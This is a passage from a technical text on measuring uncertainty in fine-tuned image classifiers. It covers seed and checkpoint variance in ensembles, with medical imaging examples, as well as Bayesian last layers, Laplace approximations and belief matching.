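A distance score depends on the features of a single network. Another approach is to fine-tune several networks and look for images on which their predictions differ. Networks with almost the same test accuracy can predict very different probabilities for the same patient, even if only the order of their training images differed. Comparing the networks in an ensemble reveals this variation, and averaging their predictions removes much of it. But if all the networks start from one checkpoint, they share that checkpoint's errors. Using several ImageNet checkpoints reveals some of these errors on ordinary photographs, but apparently very few on chest X-rays.

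### Fifty networks trained on the same X-rays

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. They did this 50 times with the same 78,468 training images, starting weights and settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the training images. They compared the 50 networks' probabilities for every finding on each of 22,433 test X-rays.

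The natural log of the ratio between the highest and lowest probability averaged 2.45, or a factor of about 12. For one X-ray, the predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all pneumonia predictions. If a hospital used these predictions to order X-rays for a radiologist, this patient could be in the middle of the queue or near the front, depending on the seed. Across the test set, the average gap between an X-ray's highest and lowest percentile rank was 43 points.

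The factor of 12 overstates how much two networks usually differ, because it compares the two most extreme of 50. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the extremes of 50 values lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, but two values picked at random differ by only about 1.13. Two of these networks would then typically differ by a factor of

exp(2.45 × 1.13 / 4.5) ≈ 1.85

Many of the probabilities are also very small. The average for pneumonia was 0.012. A doctor might treat 0.004 and 0.026 the same way, although the second is more than six times the first.

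The test-set AUROC showed little of this. AUROC here measures how well a network separates X-rays that show a finding from X-rays that don't. The table covers five of the findings, and its last column gives the spread of AUROC between networks after leaving out the highest and lowest values.

| Finding | Typical ratio of highest to lowest probability | Mean gap in percentile rank | Mean AUROC | Spread of AUROC |
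|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 4 | 43 | 0.712 | 0.009 |
| Pneumonia | 6 | 45 | 0.760 | 0.023 |
| Effusion | 11 | 31 | 0.883 | 0.004 |
| Hernia | 16 | 49 | 0.911 | 0.067 |
| Pneumothorax | 24 | 47 | 0.873 | 0.012 |

AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so changes for individual patients can cancel. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and two do not. One network gives the sick patients probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and the healthy ones 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A second network that swaps the two sick patients' probabilities has the same AUROC, although each sick patient's probability has changed by 0.5.

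A confidence interval for the AUROC doesn't show this disagreement either. On a smaller test set of 792 X-rays, the usual intervals for pneumonia were 0.137 wide on average, wider than the 0.054 spread between the networks. These intervals account for chance in which images end up in the test set, but they don't show how a second network would classify a particular patient.

Zech and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of ten networks made the results much more repeatable. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an X-ray's predictions divided by their mean, fell from 0.543 for single networks to 0.169 for averages of ten. Averaging any ten independent numbers with the same spread would reduce it about as much, to 0.543/√10 = 0.172. The reduction therefore shows that a second set of ten networks would give nearly the same answer, but it is no evidence that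 the answer is right.

### How many images are affected?

Accuracy varies a little with the seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, gave a pretrained ResNet-50 a new head, then trained first the head alone and then the whole network on ImageNet, using 50 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, a difference of 220 images in the 50,000-image validation set. Picard considers this an underestimate because all the runs started from the same pretrained backbone. In an experiment with 10,000 small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 90.8%.

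Two networks can disagree on many more images than these differences suggest, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, counted the images on which networks disagreed in five medical datasets. They used three convolutional designs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet-B2) and one transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet. For each combination of design and dataset, they fully fine-tuned 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the head.

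An image counts as unstable if at least one of the 50 networks gives it a different diagnosis from the others. Only 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable with ConvNeXt, compared with 50% of breast ultrasound images with EfficientNet-B2. The blood-cell networks were trained on 11,959 images and were about 99% accurate, while the ultrasound networks were trained on 546 and were 88.5% accurate. Two networks picked at random would disagree less often than these percentages, because one different diagnosis among the 50 is enough to make an image unstable.

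Lockfisch and colleagues' main statistical test could not distinguish 998 of the 1,000 networks from the best network of the same design on the same dataset. That test compares overall accuracy and misses small differences. When they compared the networks image by image, only 12% of the other ConvNeXts on abdominal CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one. Some networks therefore count as "equally accurate" only because the test set was too small, or the statistical test too weak, to show which was better. On breast ultrasound, with 78 validation images and 156 test images, accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points between seeds, and even that difference was not enough to distinguish the networks.

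### Networks that differ only on a new camera

In these experiments the test images came from the same source as the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested what happens when the source changes. They fine-tuned ten ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks, all Inception-V4, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random initialisation for fine-tuning. The test photographs came from four types of camera that appeared in the training data and a fifth that did not.

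AUROC varied more between the ten networks on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. The fifth camera supplied only 287 test photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in variation (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for two of the networks. The two curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth. A developer who had only the familiar photographs could not have known that the choice between these two networks mattered.

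The calibration result is more an illustration than a measurement, because D'Amour and colleagues show only one pair of the ten networks and don't report how much ECE varied across all ten. *MVC-Bench* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of model. It trained medical vision-language models with three seeds each and found that ECE varied much more for some models than for others.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found this pattern in 30 BiT ResNets, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet from a single checkpoint pretrained on 300 million web images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. On photographs with severely reduced contrast, it averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation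 of 1.9 points, about 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

### Does disagreement match the error rate?

If networks disagreed exactly as often as they were wrong, a developer could estimate accuracy on a new scanner without labels. Under one condition they do. Suppose that on a group of images, 80% of the networks choose class A and 20% choose class B, and that A is the right answer for 80% of these images and B for 20%. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

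0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability, 0.32, provided the votes are calibrated. This means that a class with a given share of the votes is right that share of the time. For example, a class that all the networks vote for has to be right every time.

The results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that networks trained in the usual way do not naturally meet this condition, although Lockfisch and colleagues write that they do. D'Amour and colleagues compared the BiT networks with 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from random weights. They also tested both groups on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

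| Networks | Test photographs | Error rate | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random starting weights | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50, random starting weights | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT, one checkpoint | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BiT, one checkpoint | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Disagreement rose on the shifted photographs, so it works as a warning, but it stayed well below the error rate. Using the BiT networks' disagreement to estimate their error on ObjectNet would have given 25% instead of the actual 48%.

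The ratio of disagreement to error was about two thirds for the networks with random starting weights and about half for those that shared a checkpoint. Sharing a checkpoint may explain the gap, but the BiT networks were also larger and had much more pretraining data.

### Variation within a checkpoint and between checkpoints

Let p be the probability that a fine-tuned network gives to one class for one image. It depends on the checkpoint c from which fine-tuning starts and on the seed s used for fine-tuning. If a developer picks both at random, the variance of p splits into two parts:

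Var(p) = E_c[Var_s(p | c)] + Var_c(E_s[p | c])

The first part is the average variance between networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The second is the variance between the checkpoints' mean predictions.

Suppose there are three checkpoints. For a particular image, the networks fine-tuned from them have mean predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the standard deviation within each checkpoint is 0.02. The overall mean is 0.6, so the two parts are

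within: 0.02² = 0.0004
between: (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.06

The standard deviation between checkpoints is √0.06, or about 0.24. A developer who has only the first checkpoint and fine-tunes ten networks from it will get predictions of about 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The ensemble looks almost certain, and 99% of the variance is invisible to it. (If the three checkpoints are a sample from many possible ones, one should divide by 2 instead of 3, which raises the estimate to 0.30.)

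The entropy split from the first section supports the same warning. The disagreement term is about 0.003 bits among networks from the first checkpoint, but about 0.2 bits among the mean predictions of the three checkpoints.

More seeds don't help. If an ensemble uses K checkpoints and M seeds for each, the variance of its average prediction is

between / K + within / (K × M)

The standard deviation of the average is still 0.24 with one checkpoint and five seeds, but falls to 0.11 with five checkpoints and one seed each. Both options require fine-tuning and running five networks. The averaging in the X-ray experiment reduced only the second term, the variation from fine-tuning, because all 50 DenseNets had the same starting weights.

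To measure both the variance between checkpoints and the variance between seeds, a developer needs at least two seeds for each of several checkpoints. The variance of the checkpoints' observed averages slightly overestimates the variance between checkpoints, because each average still contains some noise from the seeds. To correct for this, the developer subtracts the within-checkpoint variance divided by M, the number of seeds per checkpoint.

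### Linear heads on a frozen backbone

Within-checkpoint variation can disappear altogether if the backbone stays frozen. As an earlier section noted, regularised linear probing gives the same classifier on every run. The reason is the penalty λ‖W‖². Suppose two runs ended at different weights W₁ and W₂ with the same lowest possible loss, L. The NLL is convex, so at the midpoint between them it is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends. The penalty is strictly lower there:

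‖(W₁ + W₂)/2‖² = ½‖W₁‖² + ½‖W₂‖² − ¼‖W₁ − W₂‖²

The loss at the midpoint is therefore at most L − (λ/4)‖W₁ − W₂‖². Unless W₁ and W₂ are equal, this is below L, which contradicts the assumption that L is the minimum. The constants in b can differ only by an amount that softmax cancels. If every run reaches the minimum, all heads in the ensemble therefore make the same predictions on every image, even one very different from the training images.

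Without the penalty, the trained head can still depend on the random seed. With 500 training images, the feature vectors of a ResNet-50 span at most 500 of its 2,048 directions. Plain gradient descent changes the head only along those directions, so its random starting weights in the other directions, of which there are at least 1,548, stay the same. Heads trained from different seeds therefore give different logits for an unfamiliar image whose features extend into those other directions. The penalty removes the leftover weights because they don't reduce the training loss, and this also removes the disagreement in directions where the training images provide no information.

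But the leftover disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights, so it is not a good measure of ignorance. A common initialization method gives the weights of a three-class head on 2,048 features a standard deviation of 0.031. If the unfamiliar part of an image's feature vector has length 10, each logit has a standard deviation of about 0.31 across heads. Doubling the starting weights would double this variation without changing what the developer knows.

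*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses "diversity collapse" to describe heads that give highly correlated predictions despite having different starting weights. This can happen because the heads receive the same frozen features, labels and training objective, and so tend to learn similar functions. The paper counters this collapse with an objective that rewards the heads for behaving differently away from clean in-distribution images. Because developers design this disagreement into the training, its usefulness depends on whether their idea of an unfamiliar image matches the images the model later receives.

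This helps explain why the five-head ensembles that Lehmann and colleagues trained on frozen features reduced overconfidence under cloud so little. The small improvement may not have come from averaging, because the single heads and the ensemble's heads were trained differently. They fitted the single heads with a penalty and an optimiser that searches for the exact minimum, but trained the ensemble's heads with a different optimiser, whose random steps helped make them differ. With one satellite transformer, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

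Resampling the training data produces real differences between heads. In a bootstrap, the developer draws as many images as the training set contains, with replacement, and fits a head to them. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the images and repeats others. Repeating this many times shows how much the head depends on which images are in the training set. Suppose 100 training images have nearly the same features and 70 of them show dividing cells. If the head fits this group closely, it gives such images a 0.7 probability of showing dividing cells. Changing the seed leaves this probability at 0.7, while resampling makes it vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046. With 10,000 such images, the standard deviation would be 0.005.

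This uncertainty is epistemic because more data reduces it, but it covers only the fit of the head. Every resampled head uses the same backbone and images from the same scanner. An unfamiliar image with the same features as these 100 images also gets 0.7 ± 0.046.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compared the two sources of variation on simulated data and a clinical dataset, neither containing images. Predictions varied less for logistic regression than for small neural networks. The variation from resampling the training data shrank as the training set grew.

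Resampling helps less when the networks have trainable backbones. *Ex Uno Pluria* (Nam and Lee, 2024) cites two studies in which ensembles of deep networks trained on resampled data did no better than ensembles trained with different seeds. Random variation in training already makes such networks differ, and resampling leaves each network with fewer distinct images to train on.

### One checkpoint or five?

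Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on convolutional networks in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They started with five ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet labels with the same settings but different random starting weights. They then built ensembles of five fully fine-tuned networks, either all from one of these checkpoints or one from each.

On CIFAR-100, a single network averaged 84.5% accuracy. An ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint reached 85.65%, and an ensemble of five from different checkpoints reached 86.82%, doubling the gain over a single network. On SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs in 397 classes, the same-checkpoint ensemble reached 62.23% and the different-checkpoint ensemble reached 64.65%. CIFAR-10 left little room for improvement, and the two ensembles reached 97.52% and 97.69%, respectively.

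Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain the gap with the shape of the training loss. Accuracy never dropped much along a straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The networks had settled in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions around the checkpoint. Raising the learning rate to push networks out of this basin increased their disagreement but lowered their accuracy, because they lost some of the benefit of pretraining.

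They also measured disagreement directly, using a metric from *Deep Ensembles* (2019). The metric divides the share of images on which two networks predict different classes by their error rate. A value of 100 means disagreement equals the error rate, as it would if the votes were calibrated.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the variance split. If each prediction is a list with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, the variances of its entries add up to the chance that two independently chosen networks disagree. Disagreement between networks from the same checkpoint therefore measures the variance within checkpoints, and disagreement between networks from different checkpoints measures the total variance. The last column of the table is the within-checkpoint variance divided by the total.

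| Test images | Pretraining on ImageNet | Disagreement, one checkpoint | Disagreement, different checkpoints | Share of variance within checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | with labels | 60.2 | 82.6 | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | with labels | 58.7 | 79.1 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | without labels | 66.3 | 80.2 | 83% |
| Clip art | with labels | 66.7 | 75.6 | 88% |
| Chest X-rays | with labels | 42.4 | 43.8 | 97% |

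An ensemble from one checkpoint misses about a quarter of the variance on CIFAR-100 with label pretraining, far less than the 99% in the example with three checkpoints. But the CIFAR-100 figure is an average over the whole test set, so all checkpoints may lead to similar predictions for most images and differ as much as in the example for a few. Comparing only the predicted classes also misses changes in probability, such as from 0.9 to 0.6.

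On corrupted images, the single networks' accuracy fell from 84.5% to 57.5%, and disagreement rose roughly in proportion to the errors with either kind of ensemble. With several checkpoints, disagreement came close to 80% of the error rate, which would make it a fairly good way to estimate accuracy without labels. However, this method may work better on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur than on a new stain.

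On chest X-rays, the second to fifth checkpoints added almost nothing, and the difference of 1.4 is about the size of the random variation. Each network got about 48% of the images wrong, but two networks from different checkpoints disagreed on only about 21%. Part of this shared error may be aleatoric. If an X-ray is ambiguous, all the networks can choose the most likely finding, agree and still often be wrong, which is harmless as long as their confidence is low. Alternatively, ImageNet features may miss the same evidence whichever checkpoint is used. Measuring disagreement can't distinguish these two causes.

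Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, found a similar pattern across 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, using BiT ResNet-50s pretrained on 300 million web images instead of ImageNet. Ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint with different seeds averaged 74.9% accuracy, and ensembles from checkpoints with different random starting weights averaged 76.5%. The gain was 2.8 points on ordinary photographs but only 0.3 points (from 85.9% to 86.2%) on the four specialised tasks, which involved satellite images, tissue slides and retinal photographs. Together with the chest X-ray results, this suggests that extra checkpoints help least on images that differ most from the pretraining photographs, where a developer would most want the warning. The gain may also have been small for other reasons, such as the already high accuracy on the specialised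 tasks.

Varying the fine-tuning is easier than finding more checkpoints. Mustafa and colleagues reached 75.6% from one checkpoint by also varying settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed StarSSE, which fine-tunes one network normally and then trains several others from it, usually with a higher learning rate. StarSSE reached 64.20% on SUN-397, close to the 64.65% of an ensemble built from five checkpoints, and it did better than the five-checkpoint ensemble on chest X-rays. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was less accurate than an ordinary ensemble from one checkpoint.

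Neither group reported calibration. Mustafa and colleagues did test shifted versions of ImageNet, where ensembles built from several checkpoints were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than ensembles built from one checkpoint with varied settings. But they had pretrained the checkpoints on different parts of the web collection, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using several checkpoints from the effect of different pretraining images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks on shifted images, but those ensembles also mixed network designs and kinds of pretraining.

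In the three-checkpoint example, an ensemble fine-tuned from the first checkpoint has a confidence of 0.9 on the image, while an ensemble fine-tuned from all three has 0.6. The lower confidence would probably help on shifted images but could be too low on familiar ones. A direct test would only require computing ECE for both kinds of ensemble on images from a new scanner.

### What ImageNet checkpoints have in common

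Five checkpoints with different random starting weights still share the ImageNet photographs, the 1,000 classes, the architecture and usually the image size. The variance split can include this as a third level:

total = within checkpoints + between checkpoints with the same pretraining data + between pretraining datasets

An ensemble of ImageNet checkpoints can estimate only the first two terms, however many checkpoints it includes. Suppose that networks from ImageNet checkpoints give a mean probability of 0.6 for an X-ray, while networks pretrained on radiology images would give 0.1. If both kinds of pretraining are equally reasonable, the third term is 0.25² = 0.0625, slightly more than the variance between the three checkpoints in the example.

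Training networks by different methods exposes some errors they would otherwise share. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the more two networks' training methods differ, the fewer images both networks get wrong. There are also fewer images that both get right, so an ensemble gains only if averaging resolves the additional disagreements correctly. Even changing the network's size within one family can help. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 networks each of EfficientNet-B0 and the larger EfficientNet-B4. The B4 networks disagreed on some images that all 50 B0 networks misclassified, so an ensemble of B4 networks could flag those images.

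Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal errors that they all share. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of up to ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed. On chest X-rays, these ensembles still gave wrong diagnoses, which the researchers suspect came from biases that all the members shared. Every member would also miss a lesion that was lost when the image was resized.

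The target data can also cause shared errors. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. They cite a convolutional network for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink improves accuracy on held-out images from the same clinics, so fine-tuning would favour it with every seed and from every checkpoint. The networks in an ensemble could then all confidently classify an unmarked cancer as benign. To find this error, a developer needs labelled photographs of cancers without ink.

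## What does a Bayesian output layer on frozen features measure?

A Bayesian output layer replaces the single trained head with a probability distribution over heads. The spread of that distribution measures how uncertain the head's weights remain after training on the target images. An image gets high uncertainty if its features point in a direction that few training images covered. An unfamiliar image can still get low uncertainty if its features resemble those of the training images. On frozen features, such layers have sometimes beaten a linear probe with a fitted temperature, but it is often unclear whether the improvement came from modeling uncertainty or from a better-fitted head.

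### A distribution over heads

Penalised linear probing ends at the same head on every run, so retraining can't reveal any uncertainty about the head. Bayes' rule offers a way to measure it. The developer chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before the developer sees any labels. Combining the prior with the labelled images gives the posterior, which describes the weights that remain plausible.

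The calculation is exact for a head that predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose each label is y = wᵀφ(x) plus random noise with variance σ², and the prior gives every weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Let the matrix Φ hold the training images' feature vectors as rows. Up to a constant,

−log p(w | data) = ‖w‖² / (2s²) + ‖y − Φw‖² / (2σ²)

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also normal. Its inverse covariance is the matrix of second derivatives, and its mean is the point where the first derivative is zero:

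Σ⁻¹ = I/s² + ΦᵀΦ/σ²
μ = ΣΦᵀy/σ²

For a new image, the score wᵀφ(x) has mean μᵀφ(x) and variance

φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)

This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and σ² is the aleatoric part. The labels y don't appear in Σ, so the epistemic part depends only on where the training features lie.

### Ninety-nine images

Suppose a backbone outputs two features, and all 99 training images have the feature values (1, 0). If s² and σ² are both 1, the inverse covariance is 1 + 99 = 100 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), so the head's variance is 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

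An unfamiliar image with features (0, 1) gets a variance of 1, a hundred times the 0.01 of a training image, so a detector would flag it. Another unfamiliar image, which the backbone maps to (1, 0), also gets 0.01, so the detector misses it. Every head gives the same scores to images with the same features, so no distribution over heads can distinguish this image from a training image.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, give an equivalent form that makes the comparison with the training images explicit. With unit variances it is

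φ(x)ᵀφ(x) − kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹k

where K holds the inner products between the training images' feature vectors, and k holds those between the new image and each training image. The first term is the prior uncertainty, and the second is the part that the training images remove. For (0, 1) every inner product is zero, so nothing comes off and the variance stays at 1. For (1, 0) the training images remove 99/100.

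The variance also grows with the square of the features' length. An image with features (10, 0) gets a variance of 1, the same as the image in the entirely new direction. An image with features (0, 0.1) gets only 0.01, although its direction is also new. This detector could therefore miss single-colour images, which often produce small features, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

Real training features vary at least a little in most directions. If the second feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance for (0, 1) falls to about 0.5 with 99 training images and to about 0.01 with 9,999. The latter is still far above the variance for a familiar image, now 0.0001, but a variance of 0.01 barely changes any prediction. Li and colleagues were referring to this shrinkage when they objected to using uncertainty about the head to detect OOD images.

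### The last-layer Laplace approximation

With class labels the posterior is no longer normal, because the logarithm of a softmax isn't quadratic in the weights. The Laplace approximation substitutes the normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. The peak is the ordinary penalised head, since the penalty λ‖W‖² corresponds to a prior with λ = 1/(2ns²) for n training images. A developer who already has a trained head therefore only needs to compute the second derivatives of the loss and invert the resulting matrix. With two classes and one weight vector w,

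Σ⁻¹ = I/s² + ΦᵀDΦ

where D is a diagonal matrix with the entry pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for training image i. An image at probability 0.5 counts with weight 0.25, and an image at 0.99 with weight 0.0099. Images that the head classifies confidently say little about its exact weights.

Suppose the 99 images now have features (1, 0) if they belong to one class and (−1, 0) if they belong to the other. With a unit prior, the fitted head is w = (3.35, 0) and gives each image's true class a probability of 0.966. The head's variance is 0.24 along (1, 0), compared with 0.01 in the regression example, and still 1 along (0, 1).

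To turn this into a probability, one averages the sigmoid function over the distribution of scores. A common approximation is

p(x) ≈ sigmoid( μᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)) )

The square root works like a temperature that differs from image to image. For a familiar image at (1, 0), confidence drops from 0.966 to 0.961. For an image at (1, 1), whose features are half new, it drops only to 0.94, and it doesn't fall to 0.63 until the features reach (1, 10). The variance can therefore be a useful warning even when the corrected probability is still high.

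In directions without training images, the variance is the prior variance s², which the developer chose. Keeping the trained weights and raising s² from 1 to 100 would lower the prediction for the image at (1, 1) to 0.63 as well. Familiar validation images help little in choosing s², because they lie close to the training images. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, therefore chose s² by also rewarding uncertain predictions on images of random noise.

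More classes make the covariance matrix much larger. A three-class head on a ResNet-50 has 6,147 weights and a covariance matrix of 38 million entries. With 200 bird species, the matrix would have 168 billion entries, so software usually approximates it by combining one matrix over features with one over classes. Averaging softmax probabilities over the posterior also has no exact formula. Gillis and Trappenberg note that one can either sample heads from the posterior and average their probabilities or use a closed-form approximation.

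### Confidence far from the training data

Matthias Hein and others proved in 2019 that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from the data, and Kristiadi and colleagues wanted to correct this. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input. If we multiply an image x by a growing factor δ, the result eventually stays in one region. The difference between two logits then has the form aδ + b, and as long as no two classes have logits with the same slopes, the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. If the difference is 0.5δ, for instance, confidence is 0.73 at δ = 2 and 0.99995 at δ = 20. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

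With a normal distribution over the head's weights, the standard deviation of the score grows in proportion to δ as well. The numerator and the square root in the formula above then grow at the same rate, and their ratio levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence in the limit is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min) )

where λ_min is the head's variance in the direction where it is smallest. The theorem covers a classifier with two classes, a fixed ReLU backbone and a normal distribution over the last layer's weights. It assumes the approximate formula for the probability, and it describes only the limit as one scales an input up. Kristiadi and colleagues did not extend the proof to more classes.

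The bound is below 1 but can be very close to it. In the two-class example, λ_min is 0.24, so the bound is 0.99998, and an image whose features grow along (1, 0) approaches it. More training images make λ_min smaller and push the bound closer to 1. The theorem also concerns inputs that no camera produces, because pixel values have a maximum. The differences between a slide from a new scanner and a familiar slide have little to do with multiplying every pixel by 100.

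The experiments show the same gap between extreme inputs and real images. Kristiadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a smaller convolutional network on handwritten digits, then used low confidence to detect OOD images. The scaled noise consists of random pixels multiplied by 2,000. The table gives AUROC:

| Familiar → OOD | Ordinary head | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
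|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → street numbers | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 → street numbers | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 → scaled noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 → scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| Digits → scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.096 |

The Laplace approximation improved detection on real photographs by at most 0.016. On scaled noise, it took the two CIFAR networks from near-total failure to near-perfect detection, perhaps partly because its prior variance was tuned on noise. It failed on the digits, where mean confidence on the noise stayed at 99.9%.

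A Laplace head that lowers confidence far from the training data can also lower it on familiar images. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the head's mean confidence on scaled noise was 51%, close to the ideal 50%, but mean confidence on familiar images fell from 96% to 76%. Temperature scaling, which fits confidence to accuracy on familiar images, put the same network at about 90%, so the Laplace head was probably far too underconfident on them.

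Results from another convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 are weaker still. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.84 for street numbers and 0.55 for CIFAR-100 with last-layer Laplace. The exact regression formula, applied to the same kind of features, gave 0.88 and 0.62. They argue that such layers are weak because they leave out uncertainty about the earlier layers' weights, but Wilson and colleagues dispute this.

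### Variational last layers

The Laplace approximation takes the trained head as given and adds a spread afterwards. A variational last layer learns the centre and the spread together. The developer picks a family of normal distributions q over the head's weights, and training looks for the member that maximises

E_q[log p(labels | W)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards distributions whose heads fit the labels, and the second penalises distance from the prior. The best-known version, the variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) that Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced in 2024, needs no sampling. It replaces the part of the first term that has no exact formula with a bound. For logits zₖ with means mₖ and variances vₖ, a bound of this kind is

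E[log Σₖ exp(zₖ)] ≤ log Σₖ exp(mₖ + vₖ/2)

Each training image thus reduces the variance along its own features, and the penalty keeps the variance near its prior value in other directions. In the 99-image example, the variance is again small along (1, 0) and large along (0, 1).

The bound can be loose. Suppose two logits have means of 2 and 0, and the first belongs to the true class. Without uncertainty, the loss is 0.13. If the logits are independent and each has a variance of 1, the expected loss is about 0.24, but the bound gives 0.63. The bound therefore overstates how much uncertainty raises the loss, so training with it favours a narrower spread than the true posterior's.

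*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) calls variational and Laplace last layers strong baselines for frozen backbones because they need only one pass through the network. Both model uncertainty only in the head, so they miss uncertainty about the backbone, as in the 99-image example.

### Belief matching on a frozen ResNet-50

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, applied Bayes' rule to each image's class probabilities instead of to the head's weights. Ordinary training treats a label as proof that the true class has probability 1. Their method, belief matching, starts from a prior that treats all sets of class probabilities as equally plausible and counts the label as limited evidence. The network's output then describes a distribution over class probabilities.

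With the setting that Joo and colleagues used for transfer, the label counts as 100 observations and the prior as one observation per class. For K classes, the best prediction for a single training image gives its true class a probability of

(1 + 100) / (K + 100)

This is 0.92 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but only 0.34 for 196 car models. The method therefore lowers confidence much as label smoothing does, and the effect grows with the number of classes.

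Joo and colleagues trained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Belief matching lowered the error rate from 5.4% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10, from 28.5% to 26.4% on 101 kinds of food and from 43.0% to 40.0% on cars. The CIFAR-10 head trained with belief matching also became clearly less certain about street numbers and food, while the ordinary head remained more confident on all the datasets. The belief-matching head stayed confident about photographs of cars, but CIFAR-10 has an "automobile" class, so these are shifted images with a correct answer.

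For the frozen backbone, Joo and colleagues show uncertainty only in entropy plots and report no calibration error. With ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100 itself, belief matching reduced ECE from 0.135 to 0.043. But the method doesn't record which feature directions the training images covered, so it treats large logits as strong evidence even when the image is unfamiliar.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

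Sampling many heads from a posterior makes it possible to split uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split the disagreement further, by class. If μₖ is the mean probability of class k across the samples and Var[pₖ] its variance, the contribution of class k is

Cₖ = Var[pₖ] / (2μₖ)

and the contributions add up to approximately the whole disagreement term. Dividing by μₖ matters for rare classes, because a probability that averages 0.01 can't have a variance above 0.0099 however much the heads disagree. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a class with a mean of 0.01 contributes 0.005, and a class with a mean of 0.5 contributes 0.0001.

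This lets a hospital check whether the uncertainty concerns a dangerous diagnosis. Toure and Stephens graded diabetic eye disease with an EfficientNet-B4 that had a distribution over all its weights, and set aside the 20% of photographs with the highest uncertainty. When they measured uncertainty by total disagreement, the network graded 34% of the remaining photographs of severe disease as mild or healthy. The figure was 30% when they used the largest contribution from a severe class, and 41% when they used unscaled variance.

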